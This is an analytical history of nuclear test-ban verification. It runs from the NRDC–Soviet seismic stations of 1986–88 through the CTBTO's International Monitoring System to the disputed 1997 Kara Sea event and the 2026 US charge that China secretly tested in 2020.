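The Soviet military had kept its test sites closed for decades, and seismometers 200 km away would give foreigners better data on its tests than distant arrays could. Switching the seismometers off during tests removed that risk. The Soviet government also risked admitting American scientists and getting nothing in return, which nearly happened at first.

Washington's objections were mainly political. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, and a successful demonstration would weaken its argument that nobody could verify a ban. The essay *Environmental Ethics* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the project an "absurd" private excursion, and that Archambeau lost half the federal funding for his unrelated research.

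The administration could not easily stop Americans from working in Kazakhstan, but it controlled visas for Soviet scientists. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in Nevada. The administration delayed their visas until after their planned departure date. It then said they could visit the sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yield.

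The Soviet government refused. It doubted that CORRTEX would be reliable if the host was trying to cheat, and did not want to renegotiate the 1974 treaty before the United States had ratified it. Without the demonstration, the visitors could stay only seven days. In November they went to California and chose the three sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

The administration imposed the same conditions in early 1987, when NRDC invited three Soviet seismologists for a two-month visit. Velikhov tried to resolve the dispute with a workshop on CORRTEX and seismic methods in Moscow on 12 February. He invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but they did not attend. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

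Cochran told Spencer (1995), in the interview *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, that the administration gave in after NRDC threatened to sue and Congress changed the law slightly. The permanent Nevada network started operating in early 1988, almost a year later than planned. Soviet engineers brought their own digital recording system to Deep Springs and ran it beside the American one.

The US government was divided over the project. NRDC reported "quiet encouragement and assistance" from within the executive branch and offered to hand the whole project over to the government.

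### The explosions of September 1987

The Kazakh stations could not record Soviet nuclear tests, so the two teams used chemical explosions to find out how small an explosion the stations could detect. *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1989) reports that fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three in the first week of September 1987. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the charges were 10 and 20 tonnes, and that one explosion was on the test site and the other two were outside the triangle of stations, about 200 km to the west. All three stations recorded the explosions clearly.

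The Office of Technology Assessment published one of the records, which shows a 10-tonne explosion near the test site, recorded 255 km away. Waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time, but the explosion was still clearly visible.

Amramina and Pilipenko tell what is probably the same story from inside a station. Two minutes before the planned explosion, the recorder started to move, and many people in the room thought someone had fired the charge early. H. Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, recognised the waves as those of a distant earthquake. The explosion went off on schedule, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later. Amramina and Pilipenko call the explosion nuclear, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the stations had to be off during Soviet nuclear tests.

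The coincidence was useful because a tester might try to hide an explosion behind an earthquake. Waves from a distant earthquake lose most of their high frequencies on the way, while those from a nearby explosion keep them, so analysts can tell the two apart by frequency if a station is close enough.

The stations had already shown that high-frequency seismic waves travelled well in Kazakhstan. On 21 July 1986 Karkaralinsk recorded an event of mb 4.6 from 626 km away. Its P waves stood out from the noise at frequencies up to 30 oscillations per second, the highest the portable equipment was set to record. This matters because a cavity muffles an explosion's high-frequency waves much less than its low-frequency ones.

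Archambeau and two colleagues had argued in May 1986 that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a 1-kiloton limit even if the tester fully decoupled its explosions. They assumed that waves of 30 to 40 oscillations per second would travel efficiently and that quiet sites were available. The first data from Kazakhstan supported both assumptions. Archambeau was testing his own theory, since he was also the project's scientific adviser.

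The 10-tonne result was impressive. With the decoupling factor of about 70 from the Sterling test, a fully muffled 700-tonne explosion would produce low-frequency waves about as large as those from 10 tonnes packed in rock. But the seismologists knew when and where to look. A real monitor would have to find the signal among other events and show that it was not a mine blast.

Stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect small explosions at Semipalatinsk. In July 1985 the NORESS array in Norway had recorded a 250-tonne explosion there from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. If the formula for Semipalatinsk holds for such small explosions, a 10-tonne explosion would produce waves about one-eleventh as large, less than three times the noise and too weak for NORESS to detect reliably. The nearby stations were therefore better at detecting very small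 explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment thought stations inside the Soviet Union would help more with identifying events than with detecting them.

The office also found that seismologists disagreed about how much high frequencies would improve monitoring. Three stations in granite near one test site could not show how well high-frequency waves travelled across the rest of the country. Seismologists did agree that good high-frequency data could be obtained and were worth studying.

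Amramina and Pilipenko report that the three stations could detect explosions from about 10 tonnes at 200 to 300 km, and that Soviet seismologists could locate them to within 3 to 5 km. They also say that waves from Semipalatinsk were more than twice as large as those from equal explosions in Nevada at the same distance. This agreed with the earlier evidence that the US government had overestimated Soviet yields. The seismologists they interviewed said that specialists already knew most of these results, and that the project's main achievement was to demonstrate them to the public and politicians.

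### Did it change policy?

Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with breaking the deadlock in the official talks. Cochran has also claimed a large influence on test-ban policy. The 2026 article by von Hippel and two colleagues, all of whom were participants, presents the scientists' work as a contribution to ending the nuclear arms race.

The best evidence that the agreement influenced American politics comes from Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for one year, the first binding moratorium it had passed. NRDC said that several influential moderates, including Les Aspin, saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who worked on the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine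 Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had given it no chance. He mentions both Gorbachev's moratorium and Cochran's agreement as developments that came before the vote. Neither NRDC nor Paine, who later worked there, was a neutral witness.

The vote had little direct effect. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate a few days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October. The United States never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union ended it seven months after the first station opened.

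The claim that NRDC changed Soviet policy is weaker. Gorbachev had stopped testing and promised to cooperate on verification before NRDC made its proposal, and Velikhov had already offered to let foreigners install seismometers. The project was also part of Velikhov's wider effort to open secret sites. In September 1987 he took three members of Congress to a radar station in Siberia that the US government said violated another treaty. But the leadership did not approve everything he suggested, and in February 1987 it had refused to let Americans visit a laser test site. NRDC contributed by having a specific plan, money and a willing team ready when Gorbachev wanted to demonstrate openness.

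The two governments were also holding their own negotiations. Van der Vink and Paine date the renegotiation of the verification terms for the 1974 and 1976 treaties to 1982–1990, so it began well before NRDC became involved. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment used CORRTEX, which the NRDC project's leaders had criticised. The experiment is therefore hard to describe simply as a result of their work.

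The 1990 protocol's three designated seismic stations in each country resemble the NRDC arrangement. By then, Soviet officials had also seen that American seismologists could work near a test site without revealing its secrets. This does not prove that NRDC's stations led to the protocol, since the two governments had already discussed seismographs on Soviet soil in the early 1960s.

In a 1989 article, von Hippel wrote that officials could treat independent scientists as scouts, who explore technical problems so that government experts can move quickly once they have permission. The NRDC project showed that American and Soviet scientists could run stations together near a Soviet test site and take the data out of the country. If the project had failed, neither government would have broken a treaty or lost a negotiation.

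### What became of the stations

NRDC ran the programme for about four years. In the first two or three years, the seismologists collected so much data at the original sites that they decided to move the stations, and did. Paine, who then worked for Senator Edward Kennedy, helped arrange government funding. In 1995 Cochran said the new money went through the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology, a consortium of American universities. In 2026 he recalled that it came from the Air Force.

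The US government did not want to appear to be taking over NRDC's stations, so it put its own instruments next to NRDC's and paid the same Scripps team to operate them. NRDC then withdrew. In 1995 Cochran said the stations were still running and the programme planned to have about 20 in the former Soviet Union. Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991, now hosts stations of the International Monitoring System.

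## Running a shared global network

When complete, the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) will have stations or laboratories in 89 countries. Scientists began planning such a network twenty years before there was a treaty to verify.

### Rehearsals without a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how states could exchange seismic data. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and met once or twice a year for the next two decades. Basham (1977), in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, told the Canadian government that by August 1977 the members had agreed on first drafts of the remaining chapters of their report. Agreement was probably easier because they were discussing how to share data, not whether to ban tests.

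They also had to decide what states should send each other. Level I data were measurements, such as arrival times and amplitudes, that each country took from its own recordings. Level II data were the recordings themselves. A country that received only Level I data had to trust the sender's measurements, but with the recordings it could make its own. The third report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, from 1984, discussed exchanging Level II data and included a draft operations manual for international data centres. In August 1986, a month after the first American seismometers arrived near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union made its own proposal for exchanging Level II data.

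The group tested its ideas worldwide three times, in 1984, 1991 and 1995–2000, according to Ringdal and colleagues. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, describes how 37 countries sent data for the first test over circuits that normally carried weather reports. Carl Romney was the Air Force seismologist who had argued with Soviet colleagues over the Nevada records in 1959.

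The third test, GSETT-3, began at full scale on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996). Its data centre was in Arlington, Virginia. *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3* (Mykkeltveit, 1996) explains how Norway helped other countries connect their existing stations to it. Governments were negotiating the CTBT at the same time, so the experts could show them a working system. In 1958 diplomats had received only a plan for a network, and new data undermined it within months. The Arlington centre's software later moved to Vienna in stages, while the centre continued to produce bulletins.

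In 2000 the CTBTO certified its first station, the NORSAR array, which the United States had paid for in the 1960s to record Soviet tests.

### What the network consists of

The table combines station numbers from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) with data availability from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Availability is the share of expected data that certified stations delivered.

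| Type | What it records | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 | Average availability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air | 80 | 73 | 96% |
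| Noble gas detectors at radionuclide stations | Radioactive xenon | 40 | 26 | 87% |

Fourteen of the 16 planned laboratories were also certified. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica on 5 October 2026. If nothing else has changed, 308 of the 337 facilities, or 91%, are now certified.

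Progress is now slow. The CTBTO reached 300 certified facilities in 2019 and added only seven in the next six years. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a 2020 conference abstract, notes that the remaining ones pose the hardest logistical and political problems. For the Antarctic station, for example, the team shipped about 8 tons of equipment through the Falkland Islands and crossed to Antarctica in a 77-foot sailing boat, according to Alaska Native News. The station had to be placed away from penguins and protected moss, and it runs on solar panels and batteries, using half as much power as other stations. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations, and five more were in contract negotiations.

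### Who owns the stations and who pays

Host states own and staff the stations. The CTBTO sets the technical standards, certifies each station and checks it again after major equipment changes. It also pays most of the running costs, except at the auxiliary seismic stations. Hosts of those stations have to pay for operation, maintenance and security, while the CTBTO pays for authenticating the data and sending them to Vienna.

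This works well when an auxiliary station belongs to a national or international earthquake network that already has a maintenance programme. Poorer countries without such a network have struggled. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have contributed money or other help. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025.

The CTBTO depends on host countries even where it pays. In 2025 it sent 350 shipments to 63 of them, and a delay at customs can keep a broken station out of action. It therefore asks each host to sign an agreement that exempts the CTBTO's equipment from taxes and duties. Only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force. A host can also cut off a station's data.

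Countries that have not ratified the treaty still run stations. According to Kommersant, Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, and the CTBTO certified the last of the 32 in December 2023, shortly after Russia withdrew its ratification.

### From the sensor to the bulletin

The instruments at a primary seismic station turn ground motion into a stream of numbers. The station's equipment attaches a digital signature, a short code calculated from the numbers and a secret key. The data centre in Vienna has a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone alters even one number on the way, the check fails.

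Signing the data lets other states accept it from equipment owned by the country they are monitoring. But a signature would not have removed the West's worry of 1958, because switching the wires between the sensor and the signing device would produce false data with a valid signature. Station operators help guard against this by calibrating the seismic instruments every year. A reversed signal would also disagree with neighbouring stations whenever a large earthquake occurred.

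The data then travel to Vienna in near real time over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land links. Computers at the International Data Centre (IDC) detect arrivals and group them into events. They request recordings from auxiliary stations to improve the event locations and revise the automatic event lists as more data come in.

Analysts then check the lists, correct mistakes and add events that the computers missed. Oleson (2015) reports in *Beyond the bomb* that analysts reviewed about 100 to 300 new events a day, and more than 1,000 on some days. Their work goes into the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

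Technical experts from the member states help decide how this software works. In 2025 they agreed to replace the program that groups arrivals into events with a newer one called NET-VISA. It uses Bayesian statistics, combining new signals with what is already known about where events usually occur and how the stations perform. Such a program has to allow for events in places that have always been quiet, since a state might test there. Analysts still review the results.

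Member states receive both the bulletins and the raw data, so they do not have to wait for the IDC's analysts or accept their conclusions.

### Screening without a verdict

The IDC screens out the clearly natural events but does not say which of the rest were nuclear tests. "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature," Randy Bell, then the IDC's director, told Oleson.

Ringdal and colleagues explain that the treaty leaves this judgement to the member states, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency's secretariat makes such assessments itself. One good reason for the CTBT arrangement is that the IDC might otherwise have to accuse a country that runs its stations and pays part of its budget. Another is that some governments have secret evidence that the IDC never sees. William Potter, an American non-proliferation specialist, thinks the CTBTO's data are credible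 partly because its work is technical and not political.

The arrangement is harder on states with few seismologists. They get the same data as the United States but may not be able to interpret it, and may have to rely on an ally's opinion.

National data centres are meant to solve this problem. Each state can set one up to receive the data, analyse them and advise its government. NORSAR does this for Norway and has staff on duty around the clock. It gave the Norwegian government detailed assessments of the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests, including information that the CTBTO has no mandate to give its members. A national centre can also add data from local stations, which may be closer to the event than any in the IMS.

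In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme to help every member set up a centre. By the end of 2025, 17 states had established or revived one with its help, most recently Somalia and Latvia. The CTBTO also offers free analysis software. It is preparing a service, provided for in the treaty's protocol, that would let a state ask the IDC to examine a particular event more closely. The IDC could, for example, compare the event's waveforms with those of earlier events and calculate its moment tensor. The state would still have to draw its own conclusion.

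### Evidence that an explosion was nuclear

Splitting uranium or plutonium produces radioactive substances, such as barium-140 and caesium-137, in known proportions. Most of them stick to dust, which radionuclide stations collect by drawing air through filters. The stations then measure the gamma rays the dust gives off, and laboratories recheck some of the samples.

An underground test can keep all this dust in the ground. Xenon is more likely to escape because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with rock. This is why 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations are also meant to have noble gas detectors.

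Xenon alone does not prove that there was a test, since nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release it too. The CTBTO has therefore been studying the normal background, using three mobile detectors in Japan among other methods. Another clue comes from the proportions of different kinds of xenon, which decay at different rates:

fraction left = (1/2)^(time / half-life)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.25 days and xenon-131m about 11.9 days. Fifty days after the gas separates from the rest of the debris, about 1 in 740 of the xenon-133 atoms is left, compared with 1 in 18 of the xenon-131m atoms. The ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m has fallen by a factor of about 40, which helps analysts estimate the age of the gas.

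Analysts also use weather records to calculate where the air came from. The result is usually a large region, which is much more useful if seismic stations have already located an explosion there at a time consistent with the air's movement.

### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced. The magnitudes below are the IDC's body-wave magnitudes, rounded. (Bowers and Selby's estimate for the first test, 3.94, is slightly lower.)

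| Date | mb | Did IMS stations find xenon that could be tied to the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, at Yellowknife in Canada |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | No |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, at Takasaki in Japan |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | No |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | No |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | No |

Dozens of IMS seismic stations recorded each of the first three tests, according to Oleson. Infrasound stations in the region also detected the 2013 explosion. Member states had the first data within hours, but the xenon didn't reach Takasaki, about 1,000 km away, until weeks later.

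Yellowknife is about 7,000 km from the test site. According to Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, the CTBTO credited the station with confirming that the 2006 explosion was nuclear (Washington Times, 2007).

The IMS has found radioactive evidence for only two of North Korea's six tests. That is below the National Research Council's estimate of at least half, but six tests are too few to show that the estimate was wrong. The tests that leaked were clearly not the larger ones. The evidence that the other four were nuclear consists of North Korea's announcements and seismic signals that were probably too large to have come from chemical explosions.

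The seismic results were excellent, but North Korea announced these tests and used the same site every time, and the smallest was well above the network's detection threshold. Many other seismometers recorded them too. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform against a small test that a state was trying to hide.

### How much of the network is working?

Each station is supposed to be online at least 98% of the time, according to Alaska Native News. The averages in the earlier table show that most of the networks fall short. The primary seismic stations delivered 88% of their data in 2024. Since 45 of the planned 50 were certified, the IDC had the equivalent of full data from about 40. The CTBTO usually quotes the share of facilities that are certified, which makes the network sound more complete than it is.

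The auxiliary stations did worst, with 84%. The hydroacoustic network reached only 85%, although all 11 of its stations were certified. One damaged seabed cable can cut off half a station, and repairing it requires a special ship. In July 2026, the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reported that the hydroacoustic network had full coverage for the first time, after a repair at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

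Much of the equipment is getting old. The CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects at certified facilities in 2025, and it has kept some reliable equipment running beyond its planned lifetime to save money. The communications network was available 96.6% of the time, below its target of 99.5%. The CTBTO blames most of the shortfall on power cuts and maintenance at certain stations.

### The budget and who has paid

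The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The organisation usually gives the total as $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar, but at the July 2025 exchange rate it was about $149 million. The 2026 budget is the same size by the CTBTO's count, with no allowance for inflation.

According to the CTBTO, its member states provided about $3.1 billion from 1997 to 2025. Around 80% went on verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations, so most of the cost of a permanent network comes after construction.

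Payments have become less reliable. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, compared with about 95% at the end of 2024. Roughly $13 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states that had paid in full by 31 December, including Russia but not the United States.

The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that 95 states had paid their 2026 contributions in full by 23 August. The United States, Russia and China had not, though China had paid part of its share and all three still had four months left to pay.

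The United States has underpaid before. From 2002 the Bush administration held back about $800,000 of its yearly dues of about $23 million because it doubted that on-site inspections would be effective. In 2006 the State Department requested only $14 million. Yet the United States has also made large voluntary gifts, which let the donor choose what to pay for. The CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* describes one of up to $25.5 million to rebuild a hydroacoustic station in the French Southern Territories.

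Other states have helped by giving up refunds. The CTBTO had $26.1 million left over from 2022–2023, and its members let it keep $12.4 million, most of it for maintaining the stations.

The shared network is still fairly cheap for countries with good monitoring systems of their own. In 2015, the United States hosted only about 10% of the working stations but received data from all of them. Terry Wallace, by then at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Oleson that such countries would always look first to their own systems, which are more sensitive in the places they care about. He saw the IMS's main benefit as covering the whole world without being aimed at particular countries.

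### Who else may use the data

A state only has to sign the treaty to receive the data, so the United States, China and Russia get them even though none of them is currently a ratifying state. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and have no right to the data.

Researchers outside governments have to apply for specific data by proposing a project, and the data are free if the CTBTO approves. At the end of 2025 there were 28 active contracts covering 60 users in 13 countries. This system is far more restrictive than the WWSSN, whose films anyone could buy. University seismologists can still check many government claims using other, open networks, but these are less useful for infrasound or xenon.

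At first, some people involved wanted to use the data only for monitoring tests. Opinion changed after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people. IMS stations had recorded the earthquake that caused it. The CTBTO now has agreements to supply data for tsunami warnings in 22 countries, with Cuba and Peru the latest to sign.

After the Japanese earthquake of 2011, the stations also tracked radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima power plant. In 2013 infrasound stations followed the sound of the Chelyabinsk meteor in Russia as the sound circled the Earth, and one station in or near Alaska recorded it three times. Other researchers use the data to study volcanoes and whales.

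These uses give governments a reason to host and pay for stations even if they are not worried about nuclear tests. They can also improve the monitoring. Bell pointed out that what he considered noise might be another scientist's signal, and that a better way to find that signal could help the IDC look for smaller explosions.

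## Judging a disputed event

The IDC supplies the records, but each state has to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A weak signal near Russia's test site in 1997 and another near China's in 2020 each led the United States to suspect a secret test. It dropped the charge against Russia after eleven weeks but still maintains the one against China.

### The Kara Sea event of 1997

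In the summer of 1997, American intelligence saw activity at Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya that looked like preparations for a test. Russia said its experiments there stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction. On 16 August, stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 in the region, and some US officials suspected that Russia had broken the treaty it had signed the year before. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and newspapers reported the suspicion at the end of August. Russia replied that the event was an earthquake.

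Seismologists located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. Outsiders could check the location because several of the stations shared their data openly. A tester would have had to drill into the seabed to set off a bomb there. Activity at the test site had made the signal look suspicious, but it now had no obvious connection with the event.

The waves also suggested an earthquake. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University found that the S waves were much stronger relative to the P waves than in an earlier Soviet test. NORSAR found a second, smaller event in the same area about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock. Neither clue was proof, because explosions can also set off small earthquakes, and seismologists had few natural events near Novaya Zemlya for comparison.

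On 4 November the CIA announced the conclusions of a panel of outside experts. The panel found that the event had taken place under the sea, was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the test site, but could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion. The United States therefore dropped the charge mainly because of the event's location, although no one had established the cause. The phrase "False Accusations" in the title of a 1998 paper by van der Vink and colleagues refers to this episode.

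### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide it. The State Department had expressed concern about Chinese activities since 2019, but this was its first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

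DiNanno gave no time of day, but Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave one on 17 February in a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said the event took place at 09:18 GMT and registered a magnitude of 2.75 at Makanchi, an International Monitoring System station in Kazakhstan. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said it did not look like an earthquake or a mine blast.

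DiNanno had also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. When a reporter asked Yeaw about the yield of the 2020 event, he said it was impossible to tell, so DiNanno's figure should not be read as an estimate for that event. Yeaw had nothing to add about the larger tests.

### Two statements from Vienna

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, after Yeaw had given the exact time, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a possible test, so the data were not enough to establish their cause.

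The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can tell what caused the events, it is too strong to say that neither was consistent with a test. The first statement may have referred only to tests of hundreds of tonnes, which it mentions. Floyd did not explain the change, and *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) also finds it unclear. Yeaw complained that the CTBTO had previously claimed it could detect any test anywhere.

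China relied on the first statement. Its ambassador in Vienna argued on 11 February that the CTBTO's finding showed the charge to be "completely groundless", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026). The second statement removed most of the support for that argument, but it did not support the American charge either. China also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, so the accusation was useful to the American government, though this doesn't show that it is false.

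### What one station can show

NORSAR examined the signal independently and published its view on 19 February. It found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they usually are for an explosion. But it said that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good record, and that it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

This caution is reasonable because the ratio depends heavily on the waves' path, and Makanchi was the only station available for this event. Gibbons and colleagues used many stations to identify the February 2022 earthquake near Lop Nor, whose waves were about 100 times larger.

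Data from a single station also locate an event poorly. The CTBTO placed the events at 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. These points are about 59 km apart and both more than 100 km from the test site. Yeaw said the explosion was "right near" the site.

The distance between the two points may be an error. Both are almost equally far from the Makanchi station, and their directions from it differ by only about 4 degrees. When China tested a bomb in 1994, direction estimates from three of the six European arrays were off by more than that, even though the bomb was thousands of times more powerful than this signal would imply without muffling. The two events in 2020 could have come from the same place, and that place could have been closer to the test site than the coordinates suggest. In the 1997 case, a better location ended the dispute, but here the location is too uncertain to support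 either side's case.

Seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, although Yeaw also said that a chain reaction was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs". In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, said that a few tons of chemical explosive could have caused the signal. Yeaw's point about mine blasts rules out a sequence of charges but leaves a single charge possible.

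### How large could it have been?

If the event was an explosion packed in rock, it was tiny. NORSAR estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. For magnitude 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes and the National Research Council's formula for geologically active regions gives about 50, but neither formula is reliable for such small explosions.

A cavity could have hidden a larger explosion. Chemical explosions in hard rock have produced decoupling factors of 20 to 40, which would raise NORSAR's range to 60 to 600 tonnes. In a long tunnel, with a factor of 5 to 10, the range would be 15 to 150 tonnes. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, thought a cavity might hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

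*China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, takes this reasoning further. It multiplies a yield of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, assuming that a cavity muffled the explosion, and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that a yield this large points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. The argument is circular, because the only reason to assume a cavity is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the same signal fits 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive. The paper also attributes the 10-tonne figure to the State Department, though Yeaw had declined to give a figure.

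SWP suggests that the first event was the explosion and the second was the collapse of the cavity. That would be unusually soon for a collapse, since even the quick one after North Korea's largest test came more than eight minutes after the explosion. A collapse also fits poorly with the claim that the explosion was strongly muffled, because strong muffling depends on the cavity walls springing back without breaking. Two small earthquakes close together would look similar. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, but takes the charge seriously because China has offered no convincing explanation.

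### Searching for other traces

Before Yeaw gave the time of the disputed event, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, went through the public seismic data for that day and saw no sign of an explosion near the test site, according to OPB's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez also searched public earthquake databases without success. They mainly compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, and saw no significant change. That is weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and a small explosion deep in an existing tunnel might leave nothing to see. The second image was taken three days after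 the alleged test, so it would at least have shown a large new crater or obvious damage in that area.

They also suggest that Lop Nor suits decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake. But the thick salt that American and Soviet testers used lies deep underground, and Liang points out that China's past tests were in granite and other rock. The lower factors for hard rock are therefore more sensible to use.

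Kitov looked for the event with waveform cross-correlation. He knew only the date, so he searched 21 to 23 June. His program used 76 earlier events as templates and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The IDC's reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the area for those days, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 GMT on 22 June. It is probably the magnitude 4.1 earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the US Geological Survey's list and dismissed as too far from the site.

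Kitov did not identify any of the 30 events as the alleged test, but this does not show there was no test. His templates came from bulletins that began in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so none of them was a nuclear explosion at Lop Nor. The program also needs matching signals at several stations, so it could easily have missed an event that only Makanchi recorded clearly. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events, so some may be false detections.

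The search is more useful for judging how common such events are. Kitov thought most of the 30 events came from mines and other industry, because 20 of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT. A small event at 09:18 GMT, in the middle of the local afternoon, is therefore not unusual for the region as a whole.

### Who had which data, and what could settle it

NORSAR and the CTBTO had the Makanchi record and the rest of the international network's data. The American government had the same data and may have had much more. Yeaw said he had looked at "additional data", but would not say whether the charge rested on secret intelligence. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites a Washington Post report of 9 March that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests at Lop Nor. The agencies have not published the evidence.

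How much the seismic signal supports the allegation depends on where the time of 09:18 came from. If American officials searched the seismic records for 22 June and picked out a suspicious signal, its match with the alleged test is weak evidence. The match is strong evidence if they already knew from another source that China had planned a test for that minute, because with 12 detectable events a day across the region, the chance that one falls in any given minute is below 1%. The government could strengthen its case considerably by showing that it knew the time before it found the signal, though this might expose how it got the information.

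Other evidence could include intercepted conversations, photographs of equipment, or radioactive gas collected by American aircraft. No government has reported detecting such gas from this event, and it is too late to look for it in the air now because radioactive xenon decays within weeks or months.

China has the best seismic data. Its earthquake administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners, and Richards, who had helped to resolve the 1997 case, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant records. Data from stations near the event could establish its location and depth. A depth of 15 or 20 km would clear China, while a shallow one would leave the question open. China therefore has a strong reason to publish the records if the event was a deep earthquake. But it generally keeps such data closed, so its silence is not strong evidence that it has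 something to hide.

The public evidence is consistent with an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a small nuclear test. The American charge may be true, but Yeaw is much more confident than the seismic record justifies.

### How an on-site inspection would work

Under Article IV of the treaty, a state that suspects a violation can ask the other government, directly or through the CTBTO, to clarify what happened. It can also request an on-site inspection without asking for clarification first.

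The CTBT provides for a vote on each inspection, instead of the automatic inspections or the veto that the two sides had wanted in 1958. Any state party to the treaty can request an inspection, using data from the international network, its own lawfully obtained technical evidence, or both. The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 member states, which has 96 hours to decide. Approval requires at least 30 votes, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The accused state has no veto. The treaty sets no yearly quota of inspections, which negotiators had fought over in 1962. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for it and can lose the right to make others for a time.

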